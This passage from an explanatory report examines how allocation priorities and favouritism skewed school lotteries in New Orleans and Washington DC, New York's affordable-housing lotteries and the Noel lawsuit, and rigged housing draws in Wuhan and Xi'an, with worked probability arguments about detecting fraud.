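| School-specific, such as French nationals at a French immersion school | Suit the programme | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Child of staff | Attract teachers | 0 | 0 |

Schools may also have a legal reason to favour disadvantaged and disabled children. Louisiana requires four of its six types of charter school (publicly funded, privately run schools) to enrol a certain percentage of each group, according to BESE's *School Innovation and Turnaround Committee Aug 19 2025 Agenda* (2025).

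Only one New Orleans kindergarten gave priority to staff children, but such a priority can go wrong, as it did at the Petrides School in New York. According to a report published by New York City, the school favoured teachers' children to attract good teachers, calling the practice "professional courtesy". Officials never told the public about it, and they widened it to include extended relatives. If the priority had been published, other parents could at least have seen who was supposed to qualify.

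### Applicants for the same kindergarten

Valant and Walker had the rankings, priorities and placements of everyone who applied in the main round for 2018–19. The application does not ask for race, so they took race and eligibility for free school lunches from enrolment records, which covered 67% of the kindergarten applicants. For most of the others, they assumed the race and eligibility most common among applicants from the same neighbourhood. When they tested this method on children with known records, it was correct for race in 87% of cases and for lunch eligibility in 72%.

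Valant and Walker compared the success of Black and white children who had listed the same school first, to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of which schools families chose. They excluded children with a guaranteed place, mostly those already in the school's pre-kindergarten, leaving 1,144 applicants.

Black applicants were 8.6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to get into their first-choice school. The gap was 8.3 points for schools that the state rated A or B. Children eligible for free lunches were 5.6 points less likely to get in than other children.

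The racial gap is better established than the income gap. Among the 614 applicants whose race and lunch status came from actual records, the racial gap was still 8.8 points, although it was only marginally significant in a group this small (p = 0.10). The income gap fell to 4.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The racial gap came mainly from where children lived. Black applicants were 32 percentage points less likely than white applicants with the same first-choice school to live in that school's zone, and 9 points less likely to have a sibling there. They were 5 points more likely to have the priority for economic disadvantage, but few schools used it. A child admitted through zone priority can also give her younger brothers and sisters sibling priority.

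The result was reversed in grades 1 to 8. Black applicants were 5.3 percentage points more likely than white applicants to get their first choice, and children eligible for free lunches were 2.9 percentage points more likely than others. In these grades, most schools gave first priority to children from closing schools, who were disproportionately Black and poor. According to the Louisiana Department of Education's *Number of Students Seeking Most Popular Schools Far Exceeds Available Seats* (2018), 62% of children in closing schools got their first choice. A priority can therefore favour disadvantaged children, although these children qualified only because they were losing their school.

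The priorities explain little of the difference in quality between the schools that Black and white children attended. On a 0-to-4 scale based on the state's ratings, white families' first choices for kindergarten averaged 2.90 and Black families' first choices 1.79. The schools where the computer placed their children averaged 2.75 and 1.69 respectively, so the gap already existed in the applications. Valant and Walker caution that these choices may reflect poor transport or a lack of information as much as what parents wanted.

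### Rerunning the assignment under other rules

The researchers did not have the city's program, so they wrote their own version from the published rules and the data. It gave well over 95% of applicants the same place as the city's had. They then used a simplified version to test other rules, keeping every family's ranking the same. The baseline gave priority first to children with guaranteed places, then to siblings, then to children in the zone.

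The table shows how much more or less likely one group was than another to get the same first-choice kindergarten, in percentage points.

| Rule | Black compared with white | Free lunch compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −19.3 | −1.8 |
| No zone priority | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| No sibling priority | −21.3 | −4.2 |
| Lottery numbers only | +5.5 | +1.9 |
| Baseline, with disadvantage ranked last | −2.0 | +15.8 |
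| Baseline, with disadvantage above siblings and zone | +24.5 | +33.6 |
| Baseline, with 10% more seats | −21.3 | −4.3 |

Children count as disadvantaged here if they qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, or if their current school is closing or rated C or below.

Removing the zone priority nearly eliminated the racial gap, while removing the sibling priority did not reduce it. Adding seats let 3% more children into their first choice but left the gap unchanged, because the new seats went to whoever was next in line.

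The simulation's baseline gap is more than twice the real gap of 8.6 points. A likely reason is that the simplified program applied the zone priority to every seat, whereas real schools often applied it to only half. If so, that limit was already helping children who lived outside the zone, and abolishing the priority would have changed less in reality than in the simulation.

A pure lottery gives everyone who lists a school first the same chance, so the 5.5-point advantage for Black children in the row for lottery numbers only must be luck. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, but the fall from 19.3 to 1.4 is too large to dismiss as luck.

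A priority's rank can matter as much as whether it exists. When the priority for disadvantaged children ranked above those for siblings and zone, 3% more Black children and 13% fewer white children got their first choice than in the baseline. When it ranked last, the number of Black children who got their first choice hardly changed, and the number of white children who did fell by 4%. Valant and Walker conclude that no realistic change to priorities or seats could integrate the city's schools by itself.

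They also argue that an algorithm with these effects is racially discriminatory under longstanding definitions, even though it never uses race. But they add that assigning children purely by address, as most American districts do, would probably be worse and harder to measure.

Every kindergarten place was assigned under the published rules, so this was not favouritism. Whether the zone priority was impartial depends on how much weight a local school and a short journey should have relative to an equal chance at a popular school. Being close to school is a real benefit, but demand for it may have been weaker than the policy's designers assumed. The Louisiana Department of Education's *OneApp Main Round Open Now Through February 2018* (2017) reports that new zones "did not yield demand for schools close to home".

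### A stronger priority for the nearest families

From 2019–20, the district nevertheless gave proximity more weight by requiring most elementary schools to reserve some of their zone seats for children living within half a mile. *White and higher income students are more likely to benefit from OneApp's half-mile priority* (Gerry, Balfe and Weixler, 2020) examines who gained.

Nine of the 13 elementary schools that filled up in the first round offered the new priority, and all nine were in areas with above-average incomes. Among kindergarten applicants, 15.4% of white children lived within half a mile of one of these schools, compared with 9.6% of children of colour. The figures were 14.9% for higher-income children and 8.7% for lower-income children.

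The priority helped the few children who could use it. Among children who did not get a school they had ranked higher, 65% of those with the priority got into the popular school they applied to, compared with 28% of all applicants to these schools. About 70 children a year got in this way.

In Gerry and colleagues' example, the computer fills the reserved seats before the open ones, the same order that cancelled Boston's priority. But so few children live within half a mile of a popular school that a lottery alone would usually give them fewer seats than the reserve does, which may be why the reserve worked in New Orleans.

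They also found that children of colour were more likely than white children to live in the zone of at least one popular school (74% against 60%). This can be consistent with Valant and Walker's result, because a family can live in the zone of one popular school and prefer another. Valant and Walker looked only at the school each family listed first, and white applicants were much more likely to live in that school's zone.

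The main priorities remain in place. NOLA Public Schools' *NOLA-PS opens Kindergarten-12th grade applications for 2026-2027 school year* still lists siblings and living nearby as factors. The biggest change is that all schools in the parish used the common application by August 2025, whereas in 2018 a few of the highest-rated schools ran their own admissions. The district's public dashboard, NOLA Public Schools' *K-12 Main Round Match Dashboard*, shows how many seats at each school went to each priority group. Parents can now see how much a priority matters at a particular school without relying on researchers, though the dashboard hides numbers below ten.

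### Seven favours in Washington

In Washington, every child has a right to a place at a neighbourhood school from kindergarten. Families who want a different school must enter a lottery called My School DC, which leaves thousands of them on waiting lists each year. A regulation lets the chancellor, who runs the city's public school system, grant a "discretionary transfer" if it would be in the interests of both the pupil and the school system.

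Washington's inspector general found that Kaya Henderson had misused her power as schools chancellor to grant special placements between April and August 2015. Ten people had asked her for special placements, and she gave seven of them preferential treatment, according to a Washington Post article quoted in *School choice in District of Columbia* (2017). DCist, a local news site, lists the seven as four government officials, a school principal, the head of a foundation that worked with the schools, and a former classmate of Henderson's.

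One of the officials was Rashad Young, the city administrator, who earned $295,000 a year. His children had won places at a sought-after elementary school through the lottery, but he had missed the enrollment deadline. Asked why she had helped him, Henderson told investigators that city officials "do not necessarily get paid as much as we should".

Henderson refused a deaf Vietnamese immigrant who wanted her daughter to attend a school where she could practise sign language. She also refused a teacher who wanted her child near the school where she worked, and the director of a city agency, so a senior post did not guarantee approval.

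Henderson told Fox 5 DC (*Misconduct investigation finds former DC schools chancellor gave preferential treatment*) that she had made very few placements, all in extraordinary circumstances. She argued that the inspector general had shown only that they were discretionary, and that if the city's leaders wanted a chancellor to use judgement, they should accept the results. She was right that the law called for judgement, but it also specified what she had to consider. A parent's salary has no bearing on the interests of the pupil or the school system, whereas a child's need to practise sign language does.

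The inspector general sent the city council a short memo in April 2017, and the television station WRC-TV broke the story on 28 April, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Washington Post then obtained the full confidential report. Investigators had examined only one lottery season in Henderson's nearly six years in office, so the total number of favours is unknown.

Mayor Muriel Bowser said the parents were not at fault for asking, but admitted that the process was not "tight enough" (WTOP, 2017). She suspended discretionary transfers for 30 days. In October the city's Board of Ethics and Government Accountability reprimanded Henderson for appearing not to act impartially (*K. Henderson Negotiated Disposition*, 2017).

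### The next chancellor's daughter

Henderson's successor, Antwan Wilson, issued a strict policy in June 2017. Parents had to apply for a discretionary transfer on a form and give their reasons, and a committee would review each request before the chancellor decided. Staff had to immediately reject any request from a current or former public official.

By October, Wilson's own daughter had transferred outside the lottery. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Significant Activity Report* (2018) describes how. She had won a place at the Duke Ellington School of the Arts through the lottery and its admissions process, but was unhappy there. Wilson did not want to pressure his staff, so he asked his supervisor, deputy mayor Jennifer Niles, about the options. Niles called Jane Spence, the head of secondary schools, and Spence called Wilson's wife to ask which school the family wanted. They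 chose Wilson High School (the shared name is a coincidence), which had 639 children on its waiting lists that spring.

Niles testified that she had told Spence to follow all the rules and make sure there was no undue influence. But Spence did not know the transfer rules. She told investigators that the girl had "absolutely" received preferential treatment, and said anyone would understand such a call about their boss's child as a special circumstance.

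The inspector general found no evidence that Wilson, Niles or Spence had intended to evade the rules, but concluded that their personal intervention had led to preferential treatment. The family could have applied late, which would have put their daughter at the end of the waiting list. She also qualified for another kind of transfer, run by the student placement office, but nobody contacted it.

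A confidential complaint brought the case to light. Wilson and Niles lost their jobs in February 2018, and the ethics board later censured Niles, according to DCist's *Ethics board reprimands ex-D.C. deputy mayor of education for her role*. Wilson said he had told Bowser about the transfer at the time, but she said she learned of it from the inspector general's inquiry.

The new policy failed because it relied on staff rejecting request forms from officials, and Wilson never filed one.

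### Finding a biased rule and finding a favour

The New Orleans program does not mention race, so someone who read it would easily see the zone priority but not that it favoured white children. To discover that, Valant and Walker had to combine the rules with information about who applied and where they lived.

In Washington, an auditor could read every line of the lottery program and check every draw without finding anything wrong, because the favours came after the lottery, much as some organisations skip patients on a correct match run. To find them, the auditor would have to compare the pupils at each popular school with the list of lottery offers and ask to see an approved transfer for anyone not on it. There would be none for Wilson's daughter. Henderson's placements would have her approval, so the auditor would have to judge whether her reasons were good enough.

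New Orleans's published zone priority probably affected more children than Washington's favours did. In the New Orleans simulation, roughly 40 more Black children and 17 fewer white children got their first-choice kindergarten in a single year when the zone priority was removed, though the real effect would have been smaller. Washington's inspector general found seven favours in one season and one more two years later. But the favours were more clearly wrong, because knowing the chancellor is not a reasonable ground for priority in school places. New Orleans parents could also read the zone priority and campaign against it, while families on Washington's waiting lists did not know that anyone had passed them.

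Ending the chancellor's discretion would have stopped the favours, but it would not have helped the deaf mother, because lottery numbers are assigned without regard to a family's reasons. A published priority can cover some of these needs, and families can use it without knowing the chancellor. Washington now has one for disadvantaged children, and DCPS, the city's school system, lists "equitable access" among its lottery preferences for 2026–27, along with living in a school's boundary, having a sibling there and living close by. Research by the D.C. Policy Center found that such a preference might have limited effects across the city but could greatly improve access to popular schools with few disadvantaged pupils, and that reserving seats for these children could work better.

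## New York's housing lottery and the preference for local residents

New York City fills most of its new affordable homes by lottery. From 2002 to 2024, most of these lotteries reserved half the homes for people who lived in the surrounding district, though these residents typically made up only 5 to 10% of applicants. Like the zone priority in New Orleans, this rule never mentioned race, but it favored applicants based on where they lived in a segregated city. It helped each racial group in some districts and hurt it in others, and lawyers argued for more than eight years about whether the rule was discriminatory.

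### From application to lease

Private developers build the homes with public subsidies and rent them below market price to households within certain income limits. A household applies to a particular building, on paper or through a city website called Housing Connect. The table follows the account in *Noel v. City of New York*, a 2023 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

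| Step | Who does it | Random? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to a building | Household | No |
| Give each application a number, which sets its place on a list | Housing Connect | Yes |
| Move some applications ahead because the household has a preference, such as living locally | Developer, under city rules | No |
| Set aside applications whose stated income and household size fit no home in the building | Developer | No |
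| Work down the list, asking households for an interview and documents | Developer | No, but follows the random order |
| Confirm or reject each household, which can appeal | Developer | No |
| Sign a lease, if a suitable home is left | Household and developer | No |

Only the second step is random, and the others can matter as much as the draw. Income limits are one example. NYC Housing Preservation & Development's *Local Law 217 of 2019 Report* (2022) covers lotteries advertised from 2014 to June 2020. Households with what the city calls middle incomes signed a lease for about one in 250 of their applications, compared with one in 1,200 for those with extremely low incomes. The draw gave both groups the same chance of a good number. Most of the difference probably came from how many homes each building offered at each income level and how many people wanted them.

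Many applications are ineligible from the start. The news site The City (2020) reported that only 37% of the 18.3 million applications from 2014 to 2019 came from households of the right size and income. According to Amsterdam News' *Mamdani aims to speed up NYC Housing Connect and housing courts* (2026), people filed about 6 million applications for some 10,000 homes in 2024. Applications can also fail later over paperwork. New York University's Furman Center estimated that about 77% of applicants are rejected and that about half never respond to the request for documents.

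The second estimate may be misleading, because the developer may never have contacted many of these people. Craig Gurian, who led the lawsuit against the city, makes this point in Remapping Debate's *Will HPD resist the zombie calls to narrow the housing lottery door* (2026). In data from before 2020, developers never considered nearly two-thirds of local applicants or nearly 90% of other applicants, because the homes ran out first.

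Developers usually leave the processing to firms called marketing agents, which Gurian says vary enormously in competence. The agents have to review applicants in batches, a rule meant to stop them from offering homes out of order. City rules also forbid them to judge anyone who receives a rental subsidy by credit history. These limits matter because an agent could favour someone by being lenient about her documents, without changing the draw. Gurian has been one of the system's harshest critics, but sees "not a hint of anything like corruption" by the city agencies that run it.

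### Half the homes for the local district

Around 1988, New York began to reserve 30% of the homes in a new building for residents of the building's community district, one of 59 in the city. It raised the share to 50% in 2002. The city calls this rule "community preference", though in the terms used for Boston's schools it is a reserve.

The rule began under Mayor Ed Koch, when the city was rebuilding poor neighbourhoods that many landlords and residents had abandoned. Howard Slatkin, who heads a housing policy group, told City Limits that the preference became more popular as gentrification replaced abandonment as the main worry. The preference applied only when a home was first let. Someone who had moved to the district a month earlier qualified on the same terms as someone who had lived there for forty years.

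The preference greatly affected applicants' chances. In lotteries that used it between 2014 and June 2020, local residents filed 5% of the applications from New Yorkers, and people who received the preference signed 49% of the leases that went to New Yorkers. That is about one lease for every 77 local applications, compared with one for every 1,400 from the rest of the city. The true gap may be slightly wider, because the leases counted for the rest of the city probably include a few signed by locals who won a home without the preference.

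### A random draw with unequal odds

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for 100 homes, and 500 of them are local. White people make up 60% of the locals and 20% of the others. The developer first draws 50 locals for the homes reserved for them, and on average 30 of these winners are white. It then draws 50 more winners from the remaining 9,950 people, of whom about 22% are white, which adds about 11. So about 41 of the 100 winners are white, although only 22% of the applicants are.

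| Homes reserved for locals | White share of winners | A local's chance | Anyone else's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 30% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| None | 22% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Every draw is random, and race makes no difference within either group, so a Black local has exactly the same chance as a white one. White applicants do better on average because 14% of them are local, compared with 3% of everyone else. (New York uses each applicant's number for both kinds of home, which would lower the first two white shares by a point or two. The order of filling places, which cancelled Boston's priority, matters little here because so few applicants are local.)

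The effect reverses where white people make up a smaller share of locals than of other applicants. If only 4% of the 500 locals are white and, as before, 20% of the other applicants are, reserving half the homes for locals cuts the white share of winners from 19% to 12%.

Now suppose the city builds two buildings in districts of the first kind and five in districts of the second. White applicants win 140 of the 700 homes whether or not the reserve applies. Someone who examined only the first two buildings would conclude that the rule favours white people, and someone who examined only the other five would conclude the opposite. Judging the rule's effect across the whole city requires data on where the homes are and who applies for each.

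But the reserve can keep the groups apart even when it doesn't change how many homes each group gets. With the reserve, 82 of the 140 white winners get homes in the two mostly white districts. Without it, 44 do, and the remaining 96 get homes in the other five districts.

### The case against the city

In July 2015, three Black New Yorkers, Janell Winfield, Tracey Stewart and Shauna Noel, sued the city, arguing that the preference violated the federal Fair Housing Act and the city's human rights law. By 2018 the plaintiffs were Noel and Emmanuella Senat. They claimed that the preference had a disparate impact by race and perpetuated segregation, and that the city had discriminated on purpose. They did not allege that anyone had tampered with the draw.

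The city asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs had missed out because they drew bad numbers. Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The plaintiffs claimed they had lost an equal chance to compete, an injury people can suffer whatever numbers they draw. A lottery's fairness should be judged by the chances it gives people, since someone with a tenth of another person's chance may still win, and the person with the better chance usually loses too.

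The original complaint focused on "neighborhoods of opportunity", with good schools, jobs and amenities. In the 2010 census, Black people made up 22.8% of the city's population, but less than 5% in 17 of the 59 districts and more than half in 11 others. The 17 included two districts in central Manhattan where the plaintiffs had applied for homes.

The plaintiffs' expert was Andrew Beveridge, a demographer, who analysed 168 lotteries with deadlines between August 2012 and February 2017. They had attracted over 7 million applications and produced 10,245 awards. He sorted the districts into seven types by their largest racial group and by whether that group was a majority. He then made two comparisons in each type:

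- A group's share of local applicants against its share of outside applicants. In the first invented building, white people go from 20% of outsiders to 60% of locals, a relative gain of 200%, while everyone else loses 50%.
- The percentage of each group's applicants who are local, which in the same building is 14% for white people and 3% for others.

Beveridge ran these comparisons on everyone who applied, those who appeared eligible, and those who won a home. In districts where one racial or ethnic group was a majority, that group gained most from the preference at all three stages. The pattern was weaker where no group was a majority. Where white people were the largest group but not a majority, for example, Black winners were the most likely to have used the preference.

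Anti-Discrimination Center's *Expert reports show City's outsider-restriction policy in affordable housing lotteries* (2019), a summary by the group that brought the case, reports that 87% of applicants made at least three-quarters of their applications outside their own district. The local preference could therefore help these applicants with at most a quarter of their applications. The figure does not prove that they preferred to move, because most new homes are bound to be in other districts and a household that needs a cheaper flat may apply for all of them.

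### The city's reply

Bernard Siskin, a statistician the city hired, answered that the preference had no disparate racial impact across the city because "every racial group is helped somewhere", in the words of a press summary quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly. The city also argued that its lotteries served minorities well. According to the rebuttal quoted by WBUR (2019), Black and Hispanic New Yorkers won more homes than their share of income-eligible residents would predict. That comparison is weak evidence about the preference, since the same groups also file most of the applications.

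The housing department's later figures allow a better comparison, between the applications and leases of New Yorkers in all lotteries advertised from 2014 to June 2020.

| | Share of applications | Share of leases |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.5% | 38.5% |
| Hispanic | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| White | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Asian | 6.0% | 6.9% |

The shares are close, which fits Siskin's view that the gains and losses roughly cancel out, but an application from a white household was still about 25% more likely to end in a lease than one from a Black household. The preference may have contributed to this difference, but so may differences in income or in who completed the paperwork, and citywide totals cannot separate these possible causes.

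Siskin measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, which compares how two groups are spread across neighbourhoods. It is 0 if both are spread in the same proportions and 1 if no neighbourhood contains both. He simulated 145 lotteries with and without the preference. The lotteries reduced segregation between every pair of racial groups in both versions, but slightly less with the preference. He called the difference "trivial and insignificant".

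The plaintiffs replied, correctly, that the test was weak because no single housing programme could move the index much in a city with more than three million homes. If lotteries lowered the index by 0.0010 without the preference and by 0.0005 with it, the difference would look trivial, but the preference would have halved the programme's benefit.

Beveridge instead compared locals' moves with outsiders' moves, and found that outsiders' moves did more to integrate the city. Gurian later calculated that, among the moves eligible applicants wanted to make, those by outsiders would have reduced segregation between white and Black New Yorkers three times as fast as those by locals. Siskin objected that some locals would still win homes if the preference ended, so outsiders' moves don't show exactly what would happen. This is true, but locals are 5 to 10% of applicants, so the correction would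 be small.

### What the court decided in 2023

Swain dismissed the claim of disparate impact. The plaintiffs had to show that the rule harmed Black New Yorkers as a group, but their own expert had found that it helped them in some districts and hurt them in others, as it did every other group. She said the claim might have succeeded if they had shown that some districts were more desirable and that the rule made it harder for Black applicants to move into them. But they had dropped that part of their case and insisted on an equal chance in every lottery. In her view, this confused a right not to suffer racial discrimination with a right to equal competition among all applicants.

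The plaintiffs' strongest reply was that better odds in one district do not make up for worse odds in another. A Black woman in the Bronx who wants to live in a mostly white part of Manhattan gains nothing from Black Brooklyn residents' advantage in Brooklyn. She has an advantage in only one of the 59 districts, the one she is trying to leave. But Swain's test concerns the group as a whole, whose gains in one district can offset its losses in another.

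Swain ruled for neither side on segregation. She held that a rule that only slows integration can be illegal, but only if its effect is significant. She therefore rejected both the plaintiffs' argument that the rule was illegal if it allowed any less integration than an equal lottery would, and the city's argument that the rule was legal as long as the lottery as a whole made the city more integrated. She left it to a trial to decide which expert had measured the rule's effect correctly.

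She also sent the claim of intentional discrimination to trial, because the evidence about the city's reasons pointed both ways.

### Displacement and consent to build

One of the city's two main reasons for the preference was displacement, which happens when rising rents force poor residents out of a neighbourhood as it becomes more fashionable. Vicki Been, a former city housing commissioner, told the court in a statement that local people might have endured years of bad conditions and worked hard to stabilise their neighbourhood, and should have a chance to share in its recovery.

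That is a legitimate purpose, and it could justify giving local people more weight. But the rule was poorly designed to serve it because it ignored how long applicants had lived in the district and how bad their housing was. A newcomer with a comfortable flat qualified, but a lifelong resident forced out by rising rents a month earlier generally did not. Beveridge found that local applicants were no more burdened by rent than outsiders, according to the Anti-Discrimination Center. A senior housing official had also written to a colleague that the city justified the policy by pointing to displacement, but "we don't have good metrics to show that displacement is occurring".

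The other reason was that, according to officials, promising local residents half the affordable homes made it easier to win political approval for new buildings. Residents often oppose these buildings because they expect them to bring in richer people and higher rents. If officials were right, the preference might even have helped outsiders. If it allowed two buildings of the same size to go up instead of one, outsiders would have lost nothing, because half the homes in two buildings is as many as all the homes in one. The law firm Nixon Peabody also points out that without a preference, developers might build mainly where there is less resistance, which could concentrate affordable homes in neighbourhoods that already have many.

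Gurian told The City the opposite, that the preference encouraged developers to keep building in poorer districts and avoid a fight in richer, whiter ones. Deciding between these accounts would require an estimate of how many homes were built because of the preference, and where. Officials' testimony about what they heard at community meetings is much weaker evidence.

The city's political defence also made the claim of intentional discrimination harder to dismiss. A city can break the law by knowingly giving in to other people's prejudice, even if its own officials have none. The official who had written about the lack of good metrics also testified that some residents probably opposed affordable housing because they were uncomfortable with racial change. The city did not deny that some opposition was racial, but said it had adopted the rule to prevent displacement. Swain held that a trial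 would have to establish how far fear of racial change, rather than fear of rising rents, explained why the city kept the rule.

### The settlement and the new rules

The case settled without a trial. The *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, dated 22 January 2024, caps the local preference at 20% of the homes in a lottery. The cap took effect in late April 2024 and falls to 15% for buildings first advertised after 30 April 2029. In the first invented building, the white share of winners would fall from 41% to 30% under the 20% cap and to 28% under the 15% cap, compared with 22% under an equal lottery.

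The agreement makes the cap harder to avoid. If a local resident gets a home through another preference, such as the one for city employees, that home still counts towards the 20%. If six locals win this way in a lottery for 100 homes, the developer can reserve only 14 more for locals. The city also gave up the right to ask for a higher cap on the grounds of displacement or the need to win local support, the two reasons it had given for the policy. A separate settlement, for an area called the Broadway Triangle, still allows a 50% preference.

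The city paid Noel and Senat $100,000 each and their lawyers $6.25 million, but admitted no liability. The court will oversee the agreement until April 2036. Since there was no final judgment, it remains unsettled whether other cities can legally use local preferences. Mayor Eric Adams called the policy "a double edged sword" and the remaining preference a critical tool.

The outcome data are too early to show the cap's effect. NYC Housing Preservation & Development's *Local Law 217 Report* covers 20,200 leases signed between January 2022 and October 2024. Most of those homes must have been on offer before the cap began, because filling a building takes so long. New York Housing Conference's *NYHC releases case study on Housing Connect lease up delays* (2026) describes a Bronx case in which leasing 180 new flats took 27 months, including 18 months after the lottery had closed.

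Such delays have shifted the debate from who should get priority to how fast the system works. In its May 2026 plan, the City of New York (2026) aims to cut the median time for approving applicants from 210 days to fewer than 100. Applications will close after 21 days instead of 60, and the city hopes to check incomes against government records so that people don't have to send the same documents repeatedly.

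Some of the changes would also alter who wins. The city wants to let applicants say where they would like to live and opt out of lotteries elsewhere, which could spare developers from pursuing people who don't want the home. The Real Deal's *Housing lotteries frustrate landlords, tenants. Here's how to fix them* (2026) reports that the Furman Center, in a study led by Been, recommended asking applicants more about their preferences. Gurian objects that people tend to name neighbourhoods they already know, so the choice could bring back some of the segregation the settlement was meant to reduce. He wants the city to tell applicants more about unfamiliar neighbourhoods before they choose.

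The plan also shortens the period in which marketing agents must take applicants in the order of the draw, so that "serious applicants" move faster. After that period, speed would presumably matter more and luck less. This would favour households that have their papers ready and can answer an email the same day, and these are not necessarily the households that most need a home. When a tenant moves out, the home can already go to whoever applies first, because the city has extended a waiver that lets agents advertise such homes on ordinary property websites, outside Housing Connect.

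## Rigged housing draws in Wuhan and Xi'an

In 2009, a housing draw in the Chinese city of Wuhan was rigged, and the public noticed only because six of the winners had consecutive application numbers. Nobody accused New York of tampering with its housing draw, and the local preference that skewed the odds there was a published rule.

### The Wuhan draw

On 12 June 2009, Wuhan used a computer to choose which 124 of 5,141 supposedly low-income families could buy government-backed homes below the market price. Six of the winners had consecutive numbers, which aroused suspicion. All six turned out to have moved their registered addresses to the same district just days before the draw.

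Shanghai Daily's *4 on trial for home-draw scam* reports that a factory worker allegedly asked his cousin, a programmer, to write a draw program, which two temporary workers at the city's land and housing measurement centre installed on the government's computer. The group allegedly took 760,000 yuan to help 73 clients, an average of about 10,400 yuan per client, and all 73 won. The newspaper's earlier report, *5 officials sacked over housing lottery racket*, put the total at nearly a million yuan. The lower figure may be what prosecutors could document by the trial.

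The clients were probably getting a bargain. In Guangzhou, similar homes cost 4,000 yuan per square metre that year, about 30% less than others nearby, according to China Daily (2009). At those prices, the buyer of a 60-square-metre flat would save about 100,000 yuan.

After the 73 clients got their homes, 51 remained for the other 5,068 applicants. Even if the program chose among those applicants at random, the rigging cut their chances from 2.4% to 1.0%.

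Officials had also helped ineligible people enter the draw. Investigators found that the six winners had given false information about their jobs and marital status and that some officials had worked with housing brokers to forge applicants' documents, according to Shanghai Daily's *Homes for poor draw was a fraud*. Shanghai Daily's *Official admits role in housing scandal* reports that one district housing official admitted issuing false certificates that allowed government employees to enter. He was sentenced to two and a half years with three years' probation. The city sacked five other officials and disqualified the six winners, but at the time of the organisers' trial it was not known whether the other 67 clients had faced any penalty.

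### The odds of six in a row

Take any six particular applicants. In a fair draw, the first has 124 chances in 5,141 of winning. If she wins, 123 places remain for 5,140 people, and so on. The chance that all six win is

124/5141 × 123/5140 × 122/5139 × 121/5138 × 120/5137 × 119/5136 ≈ 1.7 in ten billion.

But nobody had picked those six numbers beforehand, and any other run of six consecutive numbers would have looked just as suspicious. There are 5,136 such runs (from 1 to 6 through 5,136 to 5,141), so the chance of getting at least one is about 5,136 times the chance of getting a particular one, or roughly one in a million.

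A mathematician told a local newspaper that the probability was one in a thousand trillion, which is about a billion times too small. He may have calculated the chance of six consecutive numbers in a draw with only six winners, which is about one in 5,000 trillion. This draw had 124 winners, so any of about 4.5 billion sets of six winners could have formed the run.

### Why a strange result is not proof

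A fair draw would still be very unlikely to produce this pattern, with a probability of one in a million. The probability that the draw was fair, given the pattern, also depends on how common rigged draws are and how often they produce such a pattern.

Suppose that one draw in a thousand is rigged, and that one rigged draw in a hundred contains a run of six, perhaps because a broker submits several clients' forms together. Out of a million draws, 1,000 would be rigged, and about 10 of those would contain a run of six, compared with about one of the fair draws. A draw with such a run would therefore be about ten times as likely to be rigged as fair. But if only one draw in a million were rigged, about 99% of runs of six would come from fair draws.

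The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar argument about a Philippine lottery in 2022, when all six winning numbers were multiples of nine and 433 people shared the jackpot. Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* explains that every combination, including this one, had a one in 29 million chance of being drawn. Corrupt officials who had picked the numbers at random in advance would have been no more likely to get this combination than an honest machine, and sensible officials would have rejected it as too conspicuous. Tao would take a theory of fraud seriously only if it was plausible to begin with, made the result much more likely than chance does, and still fit what happened later.

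South Africa had an equally suspicious draw in December 2020, when its lottery produced 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, followed by a bonus number of 10. DW reported that twenty people won the jackpot and that accusations of fraud followed immediately. The lottery's operator and auditors checked the draw and found nothing wrong. In *ITHUBA and RNG vendor Szrek2Solutions confirm the validity of the surprising draw*, a statement published by the World Lottery Association, the operator and its software supplier put the chance that the country's two Powerball games would produce five consecutive numbers at some point in six years at one in 37. Both had an interest in clearing the draw, but the arithmetic is right, and strange results will turn up somewhere if enough lotteries run for long enough.

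The run in Wuhan was therefore a good reason to investigate, but the changed addresses, the forged papers and the program on the government's computer were much better evidence of fraud. The run involved only six of the 73 clients, and if they had applied on different days, the public might never have suspected anything.

### The Xi'an spreadsheet

In Xi'an in 2018, people suspected a draw was rigged because of a leaked document, not a pattern in the results. By then many Chinese cities capped the price of new homes, and developers used draws to decide who could buy them. Sixth Tone reports that Shanghai's cap kept new homes in a good location at or below 80,000 yuan per square metre, while older ones nearby sold for more than 100,000.

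The developer Tianlei held a draw for 724 homes on 29 April, and 3,439 people registered, according to China Daily. On 24 May a screenshot of a spreadsheet began circulating online. Zheng's *Xian Housing Authority launches probe into alleged rigged sales lottery* reports that the spreadsheet listed the names, telephone numbers and identity numbers of more than 50 potential buyers, the flats they preferred, and their connections to the developer. Most allegedly worked in the local housing, planning, construction and land bureaus, which have power over developers. The district's anti-corruption bureau confirmed that some officials had "called" to reserve flats. The investigation extended to staff of the developer and the firm that ran the lottery, and the authorities punished officials.

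If a list like this was written before the draw, it allows a better statistical test than a run of numbers does, because the test doesn't depend on someone noticing a pattern afterwards. A list compiled from the winners would match perfectly even if the draw was fair. Each applicant had a 21% chance in a fair draw, so about 10 or 11 of 50 listed buyers should have won. The chance of 25 or more winning is less than one in 100,000. Without the leak, 50 favoured buyers among 724 winners would have been very hard to detect.

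### Making a draw checkable

Chinese cities have often tried to prevent fraud by having people watch the draw. Shanghai's rules for affordable-housing draws, *上海市共有产权保障住房（经济适用住房）申请户摇号排序工作规则* (Shanghai Municipal Housing Security and Administration Bureau, 2013), require at least three outside representatives and a notary. *Shanghai Cracks Down on Devious Practice Driving Up New-Home Prices* (Caixin Global, 2017) reports that in 2017 Shanghai followed Nanjing in sending notaries to developers' draws as well. Developers had been manipulating these draws to make homes look scarce and push up prices.

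A notary can confirm that the right official pressed the button at the right time, but a rigged program like the one in Wuhan could look exactly like a fair one on the screen. Letting anyone rerun the draw on their own computer is safer.

This is possible because computers usually produce "random" results from a starting number called a seed. The same program, given the same list and seed, always picks the same winners. Four steps make the draw checkable, and each blocks a particular kind of cheating.

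| Step | What an insider could do without it |
|---|---|
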